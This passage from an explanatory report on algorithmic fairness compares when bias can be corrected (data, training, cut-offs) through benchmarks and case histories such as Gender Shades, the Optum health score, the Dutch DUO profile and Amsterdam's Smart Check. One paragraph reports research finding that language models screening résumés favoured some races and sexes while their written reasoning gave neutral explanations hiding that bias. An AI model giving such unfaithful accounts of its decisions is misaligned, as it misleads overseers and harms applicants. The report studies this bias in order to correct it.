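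Collingridge's knowledge problem applies most clearly to the last row. In the first two, the facts are available before anyone is harmed, though often not to the firm that needs them. The sample-size limit applies to all three rows, so the facts about a small group may remain unknown long after those about larger groups are known.

A three-month pilot in a few hotels could move the recruiters' overrides up the table, because the chain would probably notice them before the practice spread. But the pilot would be too short to reveal drift and too small to show the effects of software that every hotel in a city uses.

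## Experiments on what can be corrected at each stage

According to the control problem, a fault gets harder to repair as a system moves from data to model to deployment. Computer scientists have tested a narrow version of this prediction by taking a model that treats groups unequally, correcting it at different stages, and measuring how much the disparity shrinks and how much accuracy the model loses. The prediction fails for simple scoring models, where correcting at the last stage often loses the least accuracy. It is more accurate when a model has learned to predict the wrong outcome, or when one company built the model and another has to correct it.

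### Three ways to correct a model

Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the methods into those that act before, during and after training.

Before training, a developer can change the data or the weight each record carries. Suppose the hotel provider has 1,000 employee records, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and supervisors rated 540 people in group A and 40 in group B "good", or 58% of all employees. If ratings had nothing to do with group, 58 people in group B would have a good rating, so the provider counts each of the 40 as 58/40, or 1.45, people. It counts each of the other 60 as 0.7. In group A, a good rating counts as 0.97 and any other rating as 1.05. The model then trains on data in which 58% of each group has a good rating. The method is easy to apply because the provider doesn't have to find out which ratings were wrong, but it is crude because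 deserved and undeserved ratings get the same new weight.

During training, the developer can make the model fairer by having the algorithm minimize a penalty for any gap between groups as well as the number of errors. One of the provider's two candidate models was wrong for 15.6% of the records, with a gap in accuracy of 16 percentage points between the groups. The other was wrong for 16.2%, with a gap of 2 points. If the penalty is a tenth of a point for every point of gap, their totals are 17.2 and 16.4, so the second model is better by this measure. A real algorithm applies the same arithmetic to a very large number of possible models.

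After training, the developer or the employer can change how the model's scores are used without changing the model, usually by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

Deleting the group column from the data belongs to the first family but rarely works because, as Ferrara points out, other variables, such as a postcode, carry much of the same information. The methods that do work require data on people's groups. Reweighting and penalties require the group of each past employee in the training data, while separate cut-offs require the group of each applicant when the decision is made.

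### Two cut-offs at the hotel chain

The hotel software scored 175 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 155 of 1,000 from group B above its cut-off. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising group A's cut-off by 0.4 points and lowering group B's by the same amount would shortlist 165 from each. An engineer could do this in minutes without changing the model.

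If the recruiters still rescued 25 applicants from group A and 5 from group B, the chain would select 190 and 170, a ratio of 0.89 instead of 0.8. Equalising the final numbers through the software alone would mean shortlisting 155 from group A and 175 from group B, deliberately tilting the scores to offset the recruiters' choices.

Ten applicants from group A who would have got the job now miss out. Whether the change makes the process fairer depends on which ratings are used. Suppose half of those who lose a place and half of those who gain one are able. By the supervisors' ratings, the chain used to reject 40% of able applicants in each group, and now rejects 42% in group A and 37.5% in group B. By fair ratings, group B's figure falls from 52% to about 50%, so the gap narrows. An employer that trusted the supervisors' ratings and aimed for equal false-negative rates would have made no change.

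American law probably forbids this repair. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a score from hiring software probably counts as such a test. The chain could instead lower the cut-off for everyone, but that would barely change the ratio of group B to group A on the shortlist. If it shortlisted 300 applicants from group A, it would also shortlist about 273 from group B. The ratio would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91, and recruiters would have 573 people to consider instead of 330.

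Some researchers have tried to adjust scores without asking people which group they belong to. *CAFP* (2026) describes a method that queries the model twice for each person, once with each value of the group attribute, and averages the two scores. This removes the attribute's direct effect on the score. If the hotel software never had a group column, both queries would return the same score, so the method would change nothing.

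### Comparing eleven thousand models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) used about 11,000 models to test researchers' long-held assumption that anything as simple as a second cut-off must be inferior to a correction made earlier. Most of the tasks involved predicting things like income, employment or health insurance coverage from American census survey data, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records per task.

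They measured unfairness by error rates. For the hotel chain, they would compare the groups' selection rates among able applicants and again among unable ones, and take the larger gap. If the supervisors' ratings determine who counts as able, the chain selects 60% of able applicants in both groups, and 6.7% of unable applicants in group A against 5% in group B, so the unfairness is 1.7 percentage points. If fair ratings are used instead, the chain selects 60% of able applicants in group A but only 48% in group B, so the unfairness is 12 points.

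Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers had compared methods built on models of different quality, so a better model could pass for a better fairness method. They had also demanded exact equality from separate cut-offs while allowing other methods to come merely close. To remove both flaws, Cruz and Hardt proceeded in four steps:

1. For each census task they trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 settings of each.
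2. They "unprocessed" every model, which means they gave each group whatever cut-off made the model most accurate, ignoring fairness. This revealed how good its underlying scores were.
3. They picked the single most accurate model.
4. They adjusted that model's cut-offs to meet each level of unfairness in turn, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on fresh data.

On every task and at every level of unfairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within statistical error. Methods that altered the data did poorly. Those that constrained training did better, but one took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model. The result has a theoretical basis, because if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, the best cut-offs for those scores give decisions close to the fairest accurate ones possible.

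This is evidence against the control problem in its technical form, but early work can still help. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model in step 3 came from a method that altered the data or constrained training. Cruz and Hardt attribute any benefit from such methods to better scores, and a late adjustment to those scores keeps the benefit. Exact equality can also require the employer to decide some cases at random, which a rejected applicant might find hard to accept, though allowing a small deviation from equality often makes this unnecessary.

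### What the benchmarks leave out

Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data and do not address whether error rates ought to be equal. Their comparison also treats the recorded outcome as the truth, which is reasonable for a census question about income but not for a supervisor's opinion.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) studied the effects of bias in the recorded outcome. They trained models on other people's guesses at the results of 856 school pupils, whose actual results were also recorded. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, which is the trade-off that most studies report, but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best apparent trade-off also did worse than the others against the actual results. A provider that compared corrections for the hotel software by their agreement with the supervisors' ratings could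 therefore choose the wrong one. The dataset is small, and few others record both a biased and a less biased outcome for the same people.

Defrance and colleagues also ran ten methods on the census data. For yes-or-no decisions, their results largely confirmed Cruz and Hardt's findings. In one task, they predicted health insurance coverage and checked sex, age and race at once. Separate cut-offs met the strictest limit on unfairness with 77.5% accuracy, against 78.8% for an uncorrected model. Most other methods never met that limit.

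The result reversed for scores. A common measure of ranking quality is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. This was 81.2% for the uncorrected model and about 69% after the cut-off method, while one method that constrained training kept it at 81.2%. Cut-offs produce decisions rather than scores, so they discard information that a human reader might want. The hotel chain would lose little if the software made the final choice, but more if recruiters used the scores to decide whom to interview first.

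These benchmarks measure whether a correction is technically possible and how much it reduces accuracy. They exclude the costs of lawyers, staff training, and compensation for people already turned away. They also exclude the cost of collecting each applicant's race or sex, and Defrance and colleagues describe collecting this data as often infeasible. Entrenchment could not arise because nobody relied on the models.

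### Correcting Austria's job-seeker model

In 2018 the Austrian public employment service piloted a system called AMAS to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. People with a chance above 66% would get less help, on the theory that they would manage without it. Critics objected that the published version of the model lowered the predicted chances of women and of people from outside the EU, and in 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the system.

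Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients. They ran it on 678 people under 25 who had registered as job seekers in Vienna in 2014, when caseworkers still made these judgements unaided. They knew which of them then worked for at least 90 days in the following seven months. They also trained a new model on 70% of the group and tested everything on the remaining 30%, about 200 people.

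The published model misclassified a third of the group. Only about a third had found work, so predicting that nobody would find work would have been about as accurate. Half of the people the model marked as likely to find work did not, compared with 27% in the service's own documentation.

Unexpectedly, the model gave about a fifth of the young women in the sample a high chance of finding work, compared with fewer than 2% of the young men. The women did find work more often, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference. As a result, women were more likely to lose help, including women who needed it. The table shows what each correction did, with gaps given as women's rate minus men's, in percentage points.

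| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Gap in "high chance" labels | Same gap among people who found no work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | None | 67% | 19 | 19 |
| Published model | Separate cut-offs | 64% | 2 | 4 |
| New model | None | 69% | 30 | 23 |
| New model | Reweighted records | 66% | 10 | 9 |
| New model | Records transformed to hide sex | 64% | 9 | 6 |
| New model | Constrained training | 66% | 12 | 0 |
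| New model | Separate cut-offs | 65% | 3 | 3 |

Late correction again did well, and it was the only one of these methods that Achterhold and colleagues could apply to the published model. By deployment, outsiders could no longer use the early methods, because reweighting requires retraining and they had the coefficients but not the original data.

Achterhold and colleagues call the loss of performance modest, which is true of overall accuracy. But among people who found no work, the share wrongly marked as likely to find it rose from 7% to 11% when the published model was given separate cut-offs. The rates in the study imply that the correction removed the "high chance" label from some women and gave it to a larger number of men, most of whom did not find work. The test group was small, and the published model had given that label to only about 20 people in it, so all of these differences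 are rough estimates.

The table does not cover what the model predicts. A person who works for 90 days counts as a success even if the job then ends, and Achterhold and colleagues suggest that women may take more short-term jobs. More than a quarter of the sample had received support from the service in the previous four years. The model therefore estimates how people fare in a system that helps some of them, whereas the service needs to know how they would fare without help. Finding that out directly would require an experiment that withholds support.

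### Whether an early correction lasts

AMAS was a small model that its owner could rebuild. Many newer systems start from a model that one company has pre-trained on a huge general dataset. Another company then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. If unfairness passes from the pre-trained model to everything built on it, the original developer can correct it once for everyone. If fine-tuning overwrites that unfairness, the early correction is wasted, but later users can make their own.

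Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They reduced the model's association of occupations with "he" or "she" by varying amounts, then fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to flag abusive comments. The correction weakened the association in the pre-trained model but made almost no difference after fine-tuning. However strongly they applied it, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even a model with no pre-training ended up with much the same pattern of disparities across occupations.

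Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the differences between occupations, but when Steed and colleagues removed biographies until "he" and "she" were equally common in each occupation, the bias barely changed either. They suggest that changing the number of biographies does not change the surrounding language. In the test on abusive comments, deleting every mention of a group term such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data removed the bias only if the model had no pre-training. The pre-trained model had apparently learned to treat the word as an insult before fine-tuning. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports a similar pattern.

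The effects of other early corrections may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a model to be less biased on one or more tasks and then fine-tuning it for another without further correction. Steed and colleagues read its results as evidence that such an intermediate step can reduce bias later.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) had more success with images. They confirmed that bias can carry over. A model first trained to tell men from women, then fine-tuned on 1,024 photographs, was more biased than comparable models for 4 of 11 facial features. The difference disappeared as the number of photographs grew, at about 500 for earrings and about 4,000 for bags under the eyes.

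They then tried changing the mix of photographs. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a fine-tuned model's false positive rate for such bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% in the fine-tuning photographs cut the gap to 27 points without reducing the model's performance. At 40% the gap was 5 points, but performance fell slightly. If the developer couldn't collect new photographs and gave extra weight to existing ones instead, the gap at 40% was 17 points.

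The two studies disagree about rebalancing but agree that the fine-tuning data matter more than the pre-trained model. The company closest to the people affected is therefore better placed to make corrections, since it knows what the system is for and needs a few thousand examples rather than millions. Wang and Russakovsky caution that they used one fairly small type of model and retrained all of it. A customer that rents access to a large model often can't retrain the whole model.

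### Language models that customers can only instruct

Many firms now adapt a language model with written instructions, called prompts, without training it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked whether the reassuring results on fine-tuning also apply to prompting. They gave four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected which occupation the model chose. They compared this with the models' behaviour when continuing the text without a prompt. The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94, so occupations that the models associated with men or women before prompting were still associated with them afterwards. None of the prompts they designed to reduce bias worked consistently.

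Prompting can shrink an inherited bias without removing it. In the largest model, a simple prompt reduced the average difference from 22% to about 10% but hardly changed the ranking of occupations. The correlation can therefore stay high even when the bias gets smaller.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the closest test to the hotel example. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, decided which applicants to interview from résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex. In a simple test without details about the employer, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. When the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to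 12 percentage points despite the instruction not to discriminate. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations with no sign of this bias.

Karvonen and Marks then corrected the open models by changing their internal representations. A language model represents ideas as long lists of numbers as it processes text, and the researchers found the pattern in those numbers that distinguishes, for example, Black from White applicants. While the model was running, they set that pattern to its midpoint for every applicant. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Two of the models lost under half a percent on a general knowledge test, and others lost up to 3.7%. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

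This correction happens very late, while the model is reading an application, and takes few resources. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company selling a closed model doesn't normally give its customers. The hotel provider could use it on an open model it runs itself. With a closed model, it could only rewrite its prompt, which failed.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest why prompts and light retraining have limited effects. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and then to make the same choices in everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a preference deep if the model keeps giving the same answer. In one open model with every training stage released, 9.8% of the questions produced a deep preference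 after pre-training and 12.6% did at the end of training. Over the same period, preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8% to 39%. Further fine-tuning reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and wording-dependent ones by 10.3, while rewriting the prompt reduced them by 1.6 and 5.8 points respectively.

The preference for monarch butterflies is harmless, and Vo and colleagues did not measure unfairness between groups, but related work reports similar results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models keep most of their human-like reasoning errors even when researchers fine-tune them on different instructions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports similar persistence in reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training. A developer that corrects only the later stages may therefore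 be relying on a biased reward model.

Removing bias from training data does not guarantee a fairer model either. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), researchers removed bias from a collection of text, but models fine-tuned on it improved inconsistently, and much of the apparent gain came from fine-tuning itself. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) offers a more hopeful result. It describes a way to train a finished model to unlearn stereotypes while keeping its other abilities, though this requires being able to retrain the model. It also reports that editing the model directly instead damaged its command of language.

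### Early choices that are hard to reverse

A cut-off is the easiest thing to change late because it is the last step and nothing in the model depends on it. The outcome that a model learns to predict is the hardest. In the hotel chain's case, the supervisors' ratings failed to identify 50 able people in group B, and the chain rejected all of them. Suppose their low scores are spread evenly among the 840 rejected applicants from group B, and the chain lowers that group's cut-off to hire 54 more people. Half of the 54 are able by the supervisors' ratings, and about 3 more are among the 50 whom the ratings missed. Group B's false-negative rate, by fair ratings, falls from 52% to 40%, the same as group A's, so an auditor would find no gap. Yet the chain still rejects 47 of the 50, because the new cut-off admits more of group B without changing the order in which the software ranks them.

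Correcting that order takes new ratings and a new model. A second person can re-rate an employee's work only if some record of it survives, such as guests' comments or front-desk notes. The longer the provider waits, the more employees will have left and the fewer records will remain. Retraining is as easy in the fifth year as in the first, but the evidence needed to do it properly may be gone by then. Reweighting also cannot supply records that never existed, such as how the applicants the chain rejected would have performed.

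The choice of a base model is also hard to reverse. If the provider switches suppliers, it has to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests, and the new model may have inherited biases of its own.

These obstacles are mostly legal limits and lack of access rather than technical difficulty. Separate cut-offs are easy to implement, but the law restricts them. Editing a model's internal numbers works, but the firms that most need to do it may not have access to them. Reweighting takes a few lines of code, but an outsider without the training data can't do it. A provider can keep several late corrections available through a few decisions at the data stage, such as storing the raw evidence behind each rating, recording employees' groups securely for testing, and choosing a base model that it can inspect and retrain.

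## Case histories of discovery and repair

Case histories show what it took to change a system, which benchmarks don't measure. Four are documented well enough to compare: facial analysis software, an American health-risk score, a Dutch system for checking student grants, and a welfare model in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam case is the most informative, because the city tested its model for fairness about a year before the model affected anyone.

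### Facial analysis software

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify faces in photographs as male or female. For their study, *Gender Shades*, they collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, a little under half of whom had darker skin. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

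The companies could have discovered these accuracy gaps before selling their products. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one widely used set of test photographs, so a product could misclassify many of them and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set with pictures from parliamentary websites. The gaps were so wide that a much smaller test would have revealed them.

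The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189, and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, after 190. These periods appear to run from the December notice, since the original tests were already seven months old by then. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

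| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same error, August 2018 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5% | Unknown |

Raji and Buolamwini report that error fell by 17.7% to 30.4%. These figures are percentage points, as is clear from the error rates. The relative reductions were larger, since IBM halved its error and Microsoft cut its own by more than nine-tenths.

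Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison group for the effect of public naming. Their error rates were high, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved too. According to Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman*, IBM said it had already been working on its product for nine months when the study came out, so the audit may have hurried a release that was coming anyway. But Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart, and it's hard to believe that neither was responding to the audit or to its competitors.

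IBM and the follow-up audit differed on how complete the repair was. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only the faces its product classified with at least 99% confidence. The follow-up audit counted every face the product classified and found an error rate of 17%. Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at others. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, examined 189 algorithms, most of the industry's, on tasks that included checking whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

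The case is weak evidence for either half of the dilemma. The fault was easy to find early, and correcting it late took months rather than years, partly because customers reach these products over the internet and the company can replace the model for all of them at once. We don't know what the new versions cost or what happened to people whom customers' systems had already misclassified. A separate dispute about whether the police should use facial recognition at all lasted longer. In June 2020, after protests over racial injustice, IBM left the market and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police.

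### A health-risk score that predicted costs

The American health-risk score that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness also had a fault that was easy to repair in the laboratory, but it is much less clear whether the repair reached patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied scores for about 50,000 patients of one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

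An audit could easily have missed this. The developer had designed the score to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. An auditor therefore had to question the use of cost as the outcome, much as an auditor of the hotel software would have to question the supervisors' ratings.

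Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients among those chosen | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions that flared up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
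| Chronic conditions that flare up | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and hardly reduced the share of avoidable costs, which a care programme can hope to prevent. The study's better-known figure, a rise in the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That rise measures the size of the disparity, and none of the three retrained models came close to a 46.5% share.

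Human review did not repair the fault either. Doctors made the final decisions about many patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. If enrolment had followed the score alone, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The researchers then approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. A label combining health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The model's inputs and training process could stay the same. Changing the label was easier here than replacing the hotel supervisors' ratings would be, because hospitals keep the medical records that a new label requires.

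The next steps are poorly documented. In 2019 the researchers described adding the improvements to a future version as a goal. Wyden (2024), then chair of the US Senate's finance committee, identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. A news report in the AI Incident Database says Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". The day after publication, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth by letter to show that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

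More than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told senators in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that he testified it was unclear whether anyone was still marketing this particular algorithm.

This case is better evidence for the control problem than the facial analysis case, but the obstacle was commercial rather than technical. Cost was the standard label across the industry. A 2016 evaluation compared the ten most widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A developer that switched to predicting chronic conditions would probably have looked worse in that comparison, as the third column of the table suggests. Collingridge thought competition could narrow a technology in this way. A single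 developer can change its label in weeks, but has little reason to do so while buyers compare products by how well they predict the old one.

### The Dutch student-grant profile

Dutch students who live away from home receive a larger grant, about €200 a month more according to DutchNews.nl (2024). DUO, the agency that pays it, sends officials to check whether students live where they say. It used a risk profile with three criteria to decide whom to check. The criteria were the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. DUO ran pilots from 2009 and used the profile nationally from 2012 until June 2023. The profile was based on investigators' experience and used no machine learning, so anyone at the agency could have understood it in minutes.

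People at DUO noticed a problem almost immediately. An inquiry by the accounting firm PwC, described in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, found that it was already known in 2010 that DUO's staff mainly chose vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames for home visits. Nobody examined the profile further or changed it. Some years later the agency noticed "a certain bias" in its external inspectors' reports but kept using the profile.

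Outsiders noticed the disparity in 2023, when lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended against DUO's accusations had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines algorithms, repeats this figure in its report on the case. Students who find a lawyer may not be typical, but it was hard to explain a share of 98% that way. The education minister withdrew the profile immediately, and DUO has chosen students at random since June 2023.

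Measuring the bias properly took longer because the agency had no figures on students' origins when the first audit appeared in March 2024. Statistics Netherlands supplied them for five sample years that May, according to an addendum by Algorithm Audit. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the minister then told parliament the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". By that time the profile had been out of use for almost a year.

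Privacy law can keep such data from an agency or its auditors, but it need not prevent every check. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for finding disparities without data on people's demographic groups. The test covered more than 250,000 students, and the tool picked up the disparity between students with a non-European migration background and the rest. The researchers already knew about this disparity, which made the test easier than a real search. Still, the result suggests that DUO could have found a warning sign in its own records.

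The profile was simple to stop, but its effects are harder to reverse. In November 2024 the Dutch government decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the profile between 2012 and June 2023. Because the evidence was gathered unlawfully, the decision also covers students who did misuse the grant, which the Ministry of Education acknowledged was undesirable. The minister set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, according to Linda's *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*.

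A second scheme pays damages. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) says that the profile selected nearly 25,000 students for home visits between 2012 and 2023. The ministry will offer €500 to each of the roughly 12,000 who received a visit but no penalty. The roughly 10,000 who also received a penalty can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. Up to 4,000 more received visits during the pilots, but DUO doesn't know exactly who they are, so they have to come forward.

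The ministry expects this second scheme to cost €80 million, including about €40 million in running costs. If everyone in the two main groups took the standard offer, they would receive about €26 million before interest, less than the cost of running the scheme. The two schemes together come to about €141 million. DUO began the reversals in September 2025 and expects to finish them in 2028, while the payment of damages should end in 2030.

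The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a progress report, explains some of the delay. DUO had to analyse about 10,000 files and build new computer systems. Contact details for former students were missing or out of date, and the agency had to hire outside staff because few people in government had the right expertise. DUO also wants a new, non-discriminatory profile but lacks enough clean data on past checks to validate one, presumably in part because it spent eleven years checking mainly students whom the old profile selected. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission recommends giving up such profiling and checking everyone or a random sample instead.

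The history doesn't fit Collingridge's sequence. The first warning came in 2010, before national use began, when the profile would have been easy to change. The agency had the knowledge and the power to act but did not connect them, which is closer to Gogoll's account of organisations that fail to combine what their staff know. The profile never became entrenched, because random selection could replace it at once. Croy counted the damage done before correction as part of control cost, and here nearly all of that cost was harm that built up while nobody acted.

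### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid a similar history. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. That same year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents in that scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city followed nearly every recommendation in the field of responsible AI.

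Until then, caseworkers had read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. The city hoped it would send fewer people for investigation and find more errors among them, saving up to €2.4 million a year.

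The city used a model whose predictions people can trace. It gave the model 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out nationality, sex, age and postcode. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. Its criticism led the city to drop several variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

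None of this removed a weakness in the training data. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that analysed the model with the city's help, notes that over half of those records were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. Investigators' opinions would later determine whether the model had flagged someone wrongly, so the fairness test relied on the same kind of judgement as the training data.

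The city then had to decide what fairness meant. The next table converts Lighthouse's percentages for the first version of the model into numbers of people.

| Out of 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

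Three of the four rows show worse results for non-Dutch applicants. The third row shows worse results for Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off.

### The first bias test and the correction

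The city ran its first bias test in May 2022, using applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the test showed that people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

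The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records by nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city did not try to correct other differences. Men remained worse off, and the gap in false positives between parents and non-parents grew.

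Lighthouse found that the gap between groups in the share of flags that were mistakes also widened after the correction. The table suggests how this can happen. Suppose the city equalises wrongful flags by removing the flags from 80 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, half of whom had needed investigation. That leaves 137 wrong flags out of 450, or about 30%, compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants. The gap grows from 6 percentage points to 9, so an auditor who preferred this measure would say the correction had made the model less fair.

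Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this would be hard to detect. The city judged the results good enough to try the model on real applicants.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse, and from April to July according to the city's public *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and an investigation could now affect a person's benefits. The results were almost the reverse of those from the first test.

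| | Sex more often wrongly flagged | Nationality more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model, on applications from 2021–22 | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by about 30% |
| Reweighted model, on the old applications | Men, much as before | Little difference |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than the caseworkers at picking applications that needed investigating.

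The excess flags are the easier failure to explain. In the figures for the first model, 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigation, and the model flagged 44% of those and 26% of the rest. If only 7% of applicants had needed investigation and its error rates had stayed the same, it would have flagged about 270 people in every 1,000, and nearly nine in ten of those flags would have been wrong. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed this failure by raising the cut-off score.

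The change in which groups were wrongly flagged is more puzzling. Over-correction might explain the result for nationality, but the city had not tried to correct for sex. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021. The people judging the flags may also have influenced the result, since the pilot's pattern matched the caseworkers' bias. That last explanation is speculative, and Lighthouse offers no firm account of the cause.

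Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the chance would be about one in thirty. Both examples match the reported relative difference of 22%, so the seriousness of the reversal can't be judged from that figure alone.

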